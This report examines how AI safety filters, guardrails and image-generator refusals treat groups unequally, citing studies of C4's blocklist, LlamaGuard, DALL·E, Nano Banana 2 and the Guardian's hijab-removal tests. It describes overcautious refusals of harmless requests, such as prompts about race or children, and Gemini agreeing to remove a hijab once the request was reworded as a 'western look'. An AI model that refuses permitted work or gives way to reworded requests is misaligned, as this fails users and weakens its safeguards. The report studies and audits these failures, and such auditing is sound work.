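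Benchmarks for new guardrails provide little evidence about whether filters treat groups differently. *SingGuard* reports average F1 scores, which combine precision and the share of harmful material caught, over 35 datasets in six groups of benchmarks. A filter could have the highest average and still mistake phones for guns more often in dark hands than in light ones, because the average combines everyone's errors. To detect such a disparity, a developer would need violent and harmless pictures labelled by the ethnicity of the people in them, and would have to report how often the filter misses violent pictures and flags harmless ones for each group.

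The evidence on violence against women is also thin, and it concerns harms that filters miss. Tranchese (2026), in *What counts as harm*, tested commercial image moderation on pornography that depicts men's violence against women. In a passage quoted by Culture Reframed, a group that campaigns against pornography, Tranchese argues that narrow, male-centred definitions of harm leave the tools ill-equipped to detect such violence. If so, the same service could flag a breast examination as sexual but have no category for a man choking a woman in a pornographic scene, and lowering the detection threshold would not fix this.

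## What filtering removes from training data

When a guardrail wrongly refuses a request, the user sees the refusal and can rephrase or complain. But when a filter drops a harmless page or photograph from the training data, its creator never hears about it, and users see only that the model gives less information about some subject or writes about it badly. The mistake also affects every product built on the model.

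Outsiders can rarely check these filters. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models. The reports describe eight ways of selecting or cleaning training text, from lists of banned words to toxicity classifiers, but most developers didn't release the scripts needed to repeat the filtering. It found no mention of a filter for harmful content in the reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Most of the evidence therefore comes from public collections of web text and images, where researchers can compare the data before and after filtering.

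### A word list and 30 million web pages

Google trained its T5 language models on C4, a public collection of English web pages. C4's makers started from Common Crawl, an open archive of the web, and deleted every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, which includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. A search engine first used the list to keep offensive words out of its autocomplete suggestions.

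*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version made without the word blocklist. The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but 21% of the text. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the rest, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Some of the remaining 69% of pages were harmful, since the filter's word list also targets slurs and a mostly medical cluster can contain some pornography. But a filter for obscene text had clearly deleted a lot of ordinary writing.

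The filter was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% respectively to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex marriage and dating. Most of the deletions in this sample were therefore the kind the list's users wanted.

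The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English (AAE) and 32% of pages in English associated with Hispanic Americans, compared with 6.2% of pages in white-aligned English. After filtering, AAE made up 0.07% of C4.

These figures depend on the tweet-based dialect software that Sap and colleagues used in their study of labels. For *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues had three native AAE speakers check the software's estimates. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the C4 texts that the software rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23.0% of those it rated at least 90% likely. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne.

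The 42% therefore partly reflects the removal of spam and music pages that share vocabulary with Black Twitter users. But AAE itself still seems to have become less common. Deas and colleagues searched for grammatical features of the dialect and found that the word list had made every one of them rarer. The omission of "is", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but far less prominent afterwards.

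### Newer filters on text

Developers now rely more on models that score text than on word lists. Deas and colleagues tested 16 such filters on equal numbers of AAE and white-aligned documents, and 13 gave the AAE documents lower scores on average. Most of the 16 are not strictly safety filters, as the set includes language detectors and models that rate writing quality. The comparison applies no score threshold, so it shows which dialect is at a disadvantage but not how many documents filtering would remove.

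Stranisci and Hardmeier measured removals directly. They took samples of about 100,000 pages from Common Crawl, found every sentence that named a person, and looked up the person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. Their "post-colonial" group combines people from formerly colonised countries with minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
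|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Small toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter modelled on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list and the small classifier removed sentences about women two to three times as often as sentences about men, but they removed few sentences in total. The quality filters removed far more, and they removed sentences about men at a higher rate than sentences about women. Women are about 20.6% of the Westerners named in the samples. The word list alone would lower that share to about 20.3%, while the Reddit-based quality filter alone would raise it to about 23.9%. A developer who checked only the safety filters could therefore be wrong about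 whether filtering raises or lowers women's share of the final data. The word list did not remove sentences about post-colonial people more often than sentences about Westerners of the same sex.

These are shares of sentences. C4's makers deleted the whole page when they found a listed word, so their losses would have been larger.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) extended this work to guardrails. The researchers took sentences from 102,727 English web pages and identified those that mentioned a gender or nationality, or named a person they could look up. They ran four training-data filters and three guardrails on the sentences. The filters were C4's word list, a list of slurs from Hatebase, the toxicity classifier used for the open dataset Dolma, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from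 banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and an academic model called MD-Judge. The table leaves out HateBERT because it flagged less than 1% of any group's sentences.

| Sentences mentioning | C4's word list | Slur list | Dolma's classifier | LlamaGuard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
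| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

All three guardrails and C4's word list flagged sentences about transgender people, women and Central Americans more often than sentences about the comparison groups. The paper concludes that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups, but its figures don't support that for every filter. The slur list and Dolma's classifier flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than sentences about cisgender people, and both flagged sentences about Western Europe far more often than sentences about Central America.

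The percentages are also easy to misread. LlamaGuard does not flag 38.1% of everything people write about transgender people. According to the paper, the rates come from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. Among 257,210 sentences from the same pages that no filter had flagged, each guardrail judged only 1.5% to 4.2% unsafe. (The description of the flagged set can't be quite right either. If at least one filter had flagged every sentence, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to 100% or more, and for cisgender people they add up to 77.3%.)

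Looking only at flagged sentences can distort a comparison between groups. Suppose researchers have 10,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters flag 100 sentences about group A, 80 of them through a word list, and 1,000 about group B, 400 of them through the word list. The word list therefore flags 0.8% of all sentences about group A and 4% of those about group B. Among flagged sentences alone, however, it appears to affect group A twice as much, because it accounts for 80% of them for group A and 40% for group B.

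The audit's largest result, for Central America (which includes Mexico in the United Nations' scheme), is probably its least informative about bias. A word from a mostly sexual list appeared in 99.3% of the sentences, far more than in ordinary writing about a region. Most of these sentences most likely came from pornography or escort advertising, which often uses nationality as a selling point. Birhane and colleagues found a similar mixture in image captions containing "Latina". If most of the sentences did come from such sources, the guardrails were mostly right to call them sexual, and the figure would reflect how the web writes about Central American women.

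The audit doesn't control for sexual spam. It doesn't report how much of each group's text was spam, and it didn't test the same sentence with only the group changed. Spam is also repetitive, so a few websites could supply many near-identical sentences. The margins of error for the flag rates assume each sentence is independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The transgender result has the same problem, since pornography also uses words for transgender people, though the gap there is smaller and spam may explain less of it.

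Stranisci and colleagues did collect human judgments, which could have separated wrongful flags from correct ones. Two linguistics students on an internship read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. This sounds like an error rate of about nine in ten, but there are several reasons to think that the true rate is lower:

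- The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. At least one system must be wrong about such a sentence, so the sample contains more mistakes than usual.
- The students weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, so they could keep a sentence that they considered harmful. They kept an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because some sex workers might feel unrepresented without it, and a sentence accusing Democrats of letting in masses of foreigners to gain voters because removing it would lose a political viewpoint.
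- The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but since both wanted to keep most of them, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. Their agreement score, which corrects for this, was 0.46.

Some of the flags were plainly wrong. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, and some of the systems flagged a film critic's praise for a drag queen character. The paper reports flag rates by group, but it breaks down the students' decisions only by system. It therefore can't show whether a flag on a sentence about a transgender person is more likely to be wrong than a flag on a sentence about anyone else.

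### Women in image data

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company removed violent and sexual pictures from the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train its image generator. OpenAI set the filters' thresholds low, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of the removed images didn't break OpenAI's rules.

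To test the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first produced more images of men than women, and the second produced almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

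If women and men had appeared equally often before filtering, cuts of 14% for women and 6% for men would have left women with 47.8% of the mentions. That drop of about two points seems too small to explain why female chief executives nearly vanished from the generated images. The filter may have removed particular kinds of pictures of women, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance. In either case, the overall count of removed captions poorly predicted what the generator drew. OpenAI suspected the removal was uneven because the web shows women in more sexualised contexts and because its own classifiers were biased, but it didn't measure the two effects separately.

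OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. To do this without listing categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered data, and used its answer to set the weight:

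weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would pick up broad categories the filter had thinned out, since a stronger one might have learned to copy the filter exactly.

Reweighting the filtered data reduced the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" to about 1%, and on the examples OpenAI had found, the retrained model behaved much more like the one trained on unfiltered data. But reweighting can only add emphasis to images that passed the filter. If a filter removed almost every photograph of women swimming or breastfeeding, extra weight on portraits could restore the number of women but not those scenes.

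According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), when the company trained this model it loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent content and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content, partly to reduce the bias against generating women. The people the new model drew by default were mostly white, young and female. Early versions also sometimes produced suggestive pictures, especially of women, from harmless requests, and OpenAI added other safeguards against this. The card reports no comparison with a copy of the model trained with the old filters, so it doesn't show how much the looser filters contributed to either result.

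Safety filters are only one of the steps that shape image data. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied a quality filter that runs after the NSFW filter in DataComp, a public project for comparing ways to select training images. The filter uses CLIP to score how well each picture matches its caption and keeps the top 30%. In a sample of about 11,000 pictures with a single face, the pass rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for men than for women, according to software that guessed the person's sex. The sample had 42% more pictures of men than of women before this filter and 64% more afterwards.

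Pictures of women over 20 passed the CLIP filter less often than pictures of men the same age, but pictures of boys and young men passed less often than those of girls and young women. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" also passed less often than captions with other identity words, much as in C4, even though the filter does not screen for offensive content. This may be because a photograph often doesn't show a person's sexual orientation, so CLIP gives the picture and caption a low match score. Pictures that CLIP grouped with Asian faces passed least often and those it grouped with Black faces most often, which is not the usual order of disadvantage.

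Hong and colleagues say that their results don't establish a cause, because groups may differ in which websites their pictures come from and how carefully those sites write captions. The study still gives reason not to blame safety filters for every gap in a finished collection. It also found that the NSFW filter had missed a lot. Among roughly 4,000 captions from websites that a commercial service had classed as NSFW, 211 were sexually explicit.

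### From the data to the finished model

Counting removals shows which groups lose text and pictures, but the effect on a finished model is harder to predict because it also depends on how much remains. African American English makes up only about 0.12% of Dolma by a software estimate, but that is still more than three million documents. Later training can also hide or repair a gap. Researchers can measure the effect only by testing models that differ in their filtering.

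In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, less toxic. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method, PPLM, which steers the model away from words that a classifier rates as toxic, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger settings of another method, GeDi, widened the gap between dialects. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English tweets as on white-aligned versions of the same tweets. With GeDi at its strongest setting, perplexity was almost 400 times as high on the African American English versions.

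Crowd workers also noticed the difference when they compared the models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect. The detoxified models strayed from the topic more when the tweet was in AAE. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the skew in toxicity labels, which taught the models to avoid the dialect as well as abuse.

None of the four methods filters the original training data. The closest one trains the finished model further on non-toxic comments to remove what it learned about toxic language. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested filtering directly in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They scored C4 for toxicity with Perspective, then trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the full collection and on three filtered versions.

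| Training data | Share of C4 documents kept | Chance of a toxic continuation after a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 100% | 44% |
| Toxicity score up to 0.2 | 85% | 28% |
| Toxicity score up to 0.1 | 57% | 20% |
| Toxicity score up to 0.05 | 22% | 17% |

(The last column gives the chance that at least one of 25 attempts is toxic, as judged by Perspective.)

Filtering reduced toxicity, but the strictest filter removed 78% of C4, although only 0.6% of the collection's documents were probably toxic (a toxicity score of 0.5 or more). Welbl and colleagues found that reducing toxicity also made their models disproportionately worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. Every model in the experiment was trained on data already filtered with C4's word list, so the comparison doesn't measure any damage the list had done.

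Filtering can also make a model worse at recognising abuse. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained on toxicity-filtered text wrote less toxic text but were also worse at identifying it. This was true for both C4 and the Pile, another large text collection. A guardrail built from such a model might therefore miss more harmful content, including abuse aimed at the groups the filter was supposed to protect.

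*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) reports the closest image experiment since OpenAI's. It compares models trained with and without filtering, starting from the same initial weights and seeing the data in the same order. These models produce similar pictures when given the same prompt and random starting point, so a visible difference can be attributed to the filter. The pictures for "mother" and "woman" changed, although the filtering was aimed at child abuse and not at adult women.

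The models in the text experiments are old and small, and newer ones may be less affected by gaps in their training data. Haq and Saldías tested two open models in 2026 and found that answers to instructions in AAE were slightly closer to the reference text from Wikipedia than answers to instructions in standard English. The models only had to write one sentence, so the result is little evidence of whether they can follow a long conversation in AAE. But it is a reason not to assume that a model will give worse answers to instructions in a dialect that is scarce in its training data.

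## Refusals and edits by image generators

Companies that sell image generators don't publish the pictures they block or the scores behind their decisions, so outsiders can study only what the service returns. The service may refuse a request, return no picture and no explanation, rewrite the request before generating anything, or return a picture that doesn't match the request.

### What an outsider can see

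If a request for a picture of a woman on a beach returns nothing, a chat model may have declined it, a prompt filter may have reacted to the wording, or an output filter may have blocked a revealing picture that the generator drew. Some developer interfaces report which stage stopped the request, as in the forum post about an "output" block, but ordinary users rarely get that information.

Repeating a request can help show whether a filter checks the prompt or the picture. A filter that checks only the user's words should give the same result every time, while one that checks pictures may pass one and block the next, because the generator starts from different random noise each time. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, sent 1,831 prompts three times each to Nano Banana 2, an image model from Google, and got no picture for 1,165 of the 5,493 requests. Of these failures, 735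 came from 245 prompts that failed all three times. The other 430, more than a third, came from prompts that produced a picture at least once, so the user's wording alone didn't decide them. This doesn't prove that a filter blocked the pictures, because a chat model can also refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next.

Blocked pictures also distort any study of the pictures that get through. If an output filter blocks revealing pictures of women more often than revealing pictures of men, the remaining pictures will make the generator look more even-handed than it is. Dai and colleagues partly checked for this. Of the four generators they tested, Nano Banana 2 had the lowest average score for stereotyped pictures, but that average covered only the prompts it answered. On the 297 prompts for which all four returned at least one picture, the same judging model still gave it the lowest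 score, so the missing pictures probably don't explain the result.

An image generator can ignore part of a request even when no filter has changed it. Dai and colleagues ran Qwen-Image, an open generator, on their own hardware, outside any company's product. When they asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every picture they sampled. In scenes where the model's default was strongest, it followed 97% of requests that agreed with the stereotype and 54% of requests that contradicted it. Someone who got a mismatched picture from a closed product might reasonably suspect a filter, but the mismatch alone wouldn't prove there was one.

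### Rewritten prompts

Many commercial services use a language model to expand the user's request before sending it to the image generator. Users typically can't turn this off. Developers can sometimes read the rewritten prompt, but the ordinary web page doesn't show it. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues collected thousands of these rewrites for *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026). OpenAI's DALL-E 3 expanded "a family" into a description of a picnic with an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father and three children of other ethnicities. It added the Sydney Opera House and a koala to a request for an opposition politician in Australia.

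The team wrote 280 prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room", across 14 topics. They sent each prompt in English without naming a country, then in 31 pairings of a country or territory with a language spoken there, such as Italy and Italian. They tested DALL-E 3 in January 2025 and two newer systems, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, in spring 2026.

To measure how much the rewriter changed a prompt when it named a country, the researchers compared numerical summaries of the two rewritten texts, with a score of 0 meaning no difference. The United States had the lowest score in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), and Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47 in DALL-E 3. A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since homes in Finland differ from homes elsewhere. The vocabulary is more revealing. For Switzerland and the Nordic countries, the rewriters added a few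 words such as "snow" and "chalet" to most prompts, whatever the topic, and for Egypt they added pyramids and sphinxes.

Urman and colleagues then tested whether the rewriting caused the stereotyped pictures. They gave GPT-Image's original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that have no rewriter and compared the results for four English-speaking countries. Only the prompts differed, so the comparison isolates the effect of the rewriting. Kangaroos for Australia and cobblestones for Britain stood out only in the pictures from rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, because the image models also produced some of its markers, such as bindis, from the original prompts.

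This evidence comes from only one setup. To save money, the researchers had GPT-Image use a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to rewrite prompts. A consumer product with a larger model might add different details.

Prompt rewriting can change the text that a safety filter checks. OpenAI says that a model checks all text that goes into its Images 2.5 generator, which would include a rewritten prompt. A filter could then react to an ethnicity or a garment that the user never mentioned. Rewriting also complicates matched tests, because an auditor may send two prompts that differ in one word and unknowingly test two long descriptions that differ in dozens. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's system in their study, but around March 2026 its interface began to return an empty field in place of the rewritten prompt.

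### Refusals by topic and by country

Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 44.0% of requests about race, 29.9% of those about religion and 19.0% of those about professions, compared with 21.2% overall. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed on 18 requests (0.3%) with the same prompts.

Dai and colleagues intended their prompts to be harmless. They started from published sentences that express stereotypes and had a language model turn each one into a scene that leaves the stereotyped detail open, such as "A person sprinting on a track field." Their examples of prompts that failed all three times are much less concrete. One is for "Persian people described in terms of their social and cultural outlook", and another is for a bartender "being described after taking a customer's order".

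Dai and colleagues attribute the missing pictures to prompts that combine a word for a group of people with a request to describe them. That fits the Persian example, but the bartender prompt names no ethnic or religious group. Both prompts are also odd requests for an image generator. Nano Banana 2 can reply in text, and the researchers saw it do so for race and religion prompts on the ordinary chat page. Some pictures may therefore be missing because the model treated an abstract sentence as a question. GPT Image 2 drew something for nearly all the prompts, but this does not show that Google's model withheld its pictures for safety.

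The 44.0% is also a rate for a topic, not for a group of people, so it doesn't show whether a request for Persian people fails more often than the same request for Swedish people. The benchmark kept only prompts for which Qwen-Image had tended to draw the stereotype, so it isn't a sample of what users normally ask for. The benchmark is good evidence that Nano Banana 2 returns an empty reply to requests for pictures about ethnicity or religion far more often than GPT Image 2 does.

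The study of rewritten prompts compares countries. DALL-E 3 never produced a picture for 152 of the 8,960 prompts (1.7%), even after several retries, and almost all of its refusals were of political prompts.

| Country and language of the prompt | Political requests refused by DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|
| China, simplified Chinese | 72% |
| Taiwan, traditional Chinese | 66% |
| Ukraine, Ukrainian | 52% |
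| Russia, Russian | 50% |
| English-speaking countries | under 17% |

Each row is based on only 20 different prompts. The rates probably count attempts or pictures rather than prompts, since 72% of 20 is not a whole number. Urman and colleagues describe the pattern as stricter treatment of non-Western and often undemocratic countries, but Taiwan is a democracy and Ukraine was at war. A filter that reacts to sensitive international disputes would produce a similar list. Language is another possible cause, because the prompts about China were in Chinese and the prompts about Australia were in English.

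DALL-E 3 seldom refused prompts about families, homes or jobs for the same countries. The result is therefore strong evidence that it treated political subjects unequally, but weak evidence that it avoided drawing Chinese or Ukrainian people. The gap may have closed since. Imagen 4 generated an image for every prompt, and GPT-Image-1.5 refused at most 20% of prompts on any topic, with most refusals on policing and crime, immigration and politics. The paper's main text says GPT-Image also disproportionately blocked political prompts for non-Western countries, but the appendix reports no major skew.

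*CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested several generators on 300 cultural items from 64 countries, sorted into six categories of 50. DALL-E 3 returned 97.6% of the pictures requested in the food and fashion categories but only 33.5% in the "people" category. The most likely cause is a rule against pictures of real people, rather than a filter that blocks pictures of people from other cultures, because the category consists of famous individuals requested by name, including actors, politicians and musicians. Nearly all requests for traditional clothing, which were in the fashion category, went through. DALL-E 3 also failed on about a fifth of the art requests. That category includes busts and statues, some of which may have triggered the same rule or a rule on nudity.

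Rege and colleagues don't break down refusals by country. If DALL-E 3 recognised famous Americans more reliably than famous Ghanaians, a rule against depicting real people would block more requests about Americans, and a comparison by country could make the filter look biased against Americans.

### Requests that should be refused

A safety filter can disadvantage a group by refusing harmful requests about its members less often than the same requests about others. Adultification is the tendency to see Black girls as older and more sexually mature than white girls of the same age, and researchers have documented it in schools, policing and medicine. In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, Castleman and Korolova (2025) sent Meta's image generator sexualised requests about girls that were identical except for the girl's race. The generator refused the requests about Black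 girls less often than those about white or Asian girls.

The differences were not statistically significant, but the test was too small to detect any but very large ones. Meta offers no official interface for automated requests, so the researchers used an undocumented one and sent few requests to avoid being blocked. Some comparisons may have had as few as 15 requests per group. With 15 per group, a generator that refused every request about white girls would have to let through at least five about Black girls for the gap to be significant under the standard test. The result is a reason to run a larger test, but it neither establishes a bias nor rules one out.

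Google's Imagen could not be included in the comparison because it refused so many requests for pictures of minors. A blanket refusal can't protect one group less than another, but it blocks ordinary pictures of children, such as at a birthday party or in a classroom.

The study also had 192 paid annotators estimate the ages of the people in images generated from prompts that specified a girl's age and race. They judged the Black girls from Meta's generator to be older than the white girls, by 1.2 years on average when the prompt specified age 14. An output filter that estimates age from the picture could make the same error and treat a Black girl as an adult at a younger age than a white girl, even if it applied the same rule to everyone. Nobody has tested whether Meta's filter does this.

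### Hijabs, turbans and dresses

Refusals also depend on what a company counts as harm, as edits to photographs show. *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* (Young, 2026) describes tests in which the newspaper asked several chatbots to remove items of clothing from people in pictures, including an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab. The Guardian ran the tests after a French far-right member of parliament posted a picture of a real Muslim woman that had been altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress.

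| Request | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hijab | Did it | Did it | Refused, then did it when asked for a more "western" look |
| Remove a dress | Refused | Refused | Not reported |
| Remove a Sikh man's turban | Did it | Not reported | Refused, then did it when asked for a more western look |
| Remove a nun's habit | Did it | Not reported | Did it |

Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, can't edit images, and answered that it wouldn't remove someone's hijab if it could.

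The article doesn't say how many times the newspaper repeated each request, so another attempt might have produced a different result. Gemini's different answers on the turban and the habit are not enough to show that it protects Sikhs more than Catholics. The contrast between the hijab and the dress is better supported, because two products from different companies made the same distinction.

When asked to explain, ChatGPT said that a hijab covers only the head, while removing the dress would expose the woman's body. Grok called the hijab edit a "relatively straightforward clothing/hair change". These explanations may not reflect how the systems decided, but the four results fit a rule based on exposed skin, which many nudity filters use.

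Such a rule protects people from the most damaging edits, and a classifier can check the finished picture for compliance without information about the person's identity or beliefs. It also allows ordinary changes, such as removing a baseball cap from a holiday photograph.

A rule against nudity leaves out other kinds of harm. Many women who wear a hijab regard their hair as something strangers should not see, so for them an edit that uncovers it violates their privacy. ChatGPT's reply acknowledged this when the Guardian pressed it. A rule about skin protects only the parts of the body that most Western viewers expect a woman to cover. It has a disparate impact because, although it names no religion, it mostly harms people whose religious dress covers more than that. Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an American think tank, told the newspaper that such edits may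 not clearly break platform rules but are "still harmful".

An ordinary audit would miss the problem, just as it would miss the problem with a definition of nudity that covers only women's breasts. If the auditor, like the filter, counts only nudity as harm, the audit will record no error when the filter passes the edited picture.

A company could add a rule against removing religious dress, but Gemini's behaviour shows that a rule can easily fail if it depends on how the request is worded. Gemini first refused to remove the hijab because it could not alter someone's appearance without consent. It then accepted a request for a more western look, which also changed the person's appearance without consent. A filter that compared the pictures before and after the edit would catch the change under either wording. It would also block a woman who wanted to see her own portrait without a headscarf,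 unless the service could tell whose picture it was.

Image generators can also make edits that customers never wanted. In a 2026 test at Berkeley, 22 of 25 AI headshot tools, which produce professional portraits, removed the hijab. A Muslim woman who wears a hijab would be left with a portrait she couldn't use. Safety filters probably have little to do with this failure, since a generator that has learned to associate professional portraits with bare heads could cause it without a filter.

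### Skewed pictures or a skewed filter

A higher nudity rate for generated pictures of women, like any flag rate, can come from the generator or from the detector. In a hypothetical example, a generator draws harmless pictures of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, some with bare shoulders. The detector could flag more of the women because the generator drew more women than men with bare shoulders, or because the detector flags bare shoulders more often on women. Both cases could produce the same totals.

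| | Bare shoulders (women / men) | Covered pictures flagged (women / men) | Bare-shouldered pictures flagged (women / men) | All pictures flagged (women / men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the generator is skewed | 40% / 10% | 1% / 1% | 11% / 11% | 5% / 2% |
| Only the filter is skewed | 10% / 10% | 3% / 1% | 23% / 11% | 5% / 2% |

The last column is the same in both rows, so to tell the cases apart, someone has to look at the pictures, sort them by how much skin they show, and compare the flag rates for pictures of women and men within each level. If the gap disappears within levels, the generator caused it, and if it remains, the filter is probably treating similar pictures differently. In practice, both usually contribute, and the comparison shows roughly how much. The result also depends on the sorting, because two pictures with equally bare shoulders can differ in pose, and a filter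 might react to that.

Doh and colleagues published nudity rates, which give the share of pictures that the detector labelled "hentai", "porn" or "sexy", by sex, model version and whether the adjective in the prompt was positive or negative. Because the comparison does not match pictures for exposure, the rates mix differences in how revealing the pictures are with differences in how the detector labels equally revealing pictures. The "sexy" label also makes the rates harder to interpret, since it can cover suggestive pictures with no nudity. A count of pornography alone might show a smaller gap.

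Doh and colleagues could test whether bare skin explains why the detector flagged women more often than men by running it on the face crops they made of every picture for their other analyses. The crops remove the clothes and shoulders, so if the detector still flagged women more often, bare skin could not be the reason. That result is plausible, because heat maps by Leu and colleagues showed LAION's detector responding mainly to faces.

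A test can also measure how much the generator contributes to the disparity without using a detector. Castleman and Korolova had annotators rate how revealing the clothes were, on a scale from 1 to 5, in pictures from prompts that differed only in the girl's race. Meta's generator gave Black girls slightly more revealing clothes than white girls (by 0.2 to 0.3 points), and the gap was larger for Playground, an open model (0.5 to 0.8 points). Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, another open model, showed no significant difference. The same filter could therefore produce different racial gaps in flag rates depending on the generator. Part of the measured difference could come from the annotators, who may see the same dress as more revealing on a Black girl.

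Auditors also need to know which group the person in a picture belongs to, and software that estimates this makes more mistakes for some groups than others. Doh and colleagues used three programs to classify the faces in their generated pictures by sex. For Black women drawn by Stable Diffusion 3.5 from prompts with no adjective, two of the programs were right only 58.5% of the time. The third, FairFace, was right at least 95.5% of the time for women of every race. Results were worse when the prompt included certain adjectives, and one program classified only 1% of the "unhappy" Black women as women.

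Software that mistakes women for men in pictures can make the gap in flag rates look smaller than it is. Suppose a filter flags 10% of 1,000 pictures of women and 2% of 1,000 pictures of men, and the software sorts 415 of the women into the men's group. If the sorting mistakes are unrelated to the flags, the women's rate stays at 10%, but the men's group now has about 62 flags among 1,415 pictures, or 4.3%. The measured gap is then less than 6 points instead of 8. With open generators, an auditor can avoid this by using the sex named in the prompt, as Doh and colleagues did, although the generator doesn't always follow the prompt.

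An auditor of a closed product cannot sort blocked pictures by exposure or compare face crops, because the auditor never receives those pictures. The company has the pictures, the scores and the rewritten prompts, and could run these comparisons itself.

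## Removals on social platforms: records, surveys and appeals

When a social platform removes a post, the person who made it usually still has the picture or text but rarely learns what led to the removal. A classifier may have deleted the post, or a moderator may have deleted it after a classifier flagged it or another user reported it. The moderator may have misread the rules or applied them correctly, and the rules may treat groups differently. *(In)visible moderation* (Thach, Mayworm and colleagues, 2022), a study of Twitch and Reddit, describes this process as largely invisible, which makes bias hard to assess.

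### Counting the pictures that vanish from Instagram

Witt, Suzor and Huggins (2019), in *The Rule of Law on Instagram*, tested the complaint that Instagram removes plus-size women's pictures more often than thin women's. Four times a day, their software collected the 20 newest pictures under each of 14 hashtags, such as #curvy, #fitgirl and #stretchmarks. When it checked about a month later, 19.8% of the 120,866 pictures were gone.

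The researchers sorted a sample by body size, using a published scale of ten photographs of women as a reference. They left out anything that Instagram's public rules explicitly prohibited, which left 4,944 pictures. Scaled up to the full collection, the results ran against the complaint. An estimated 24.1% of the pictures of underweight women had disappeared, compared with 16.9% for the middle group and 11.4% for overweight women. (The underweight group is broad, and includes some women whom the scale classes as average.)

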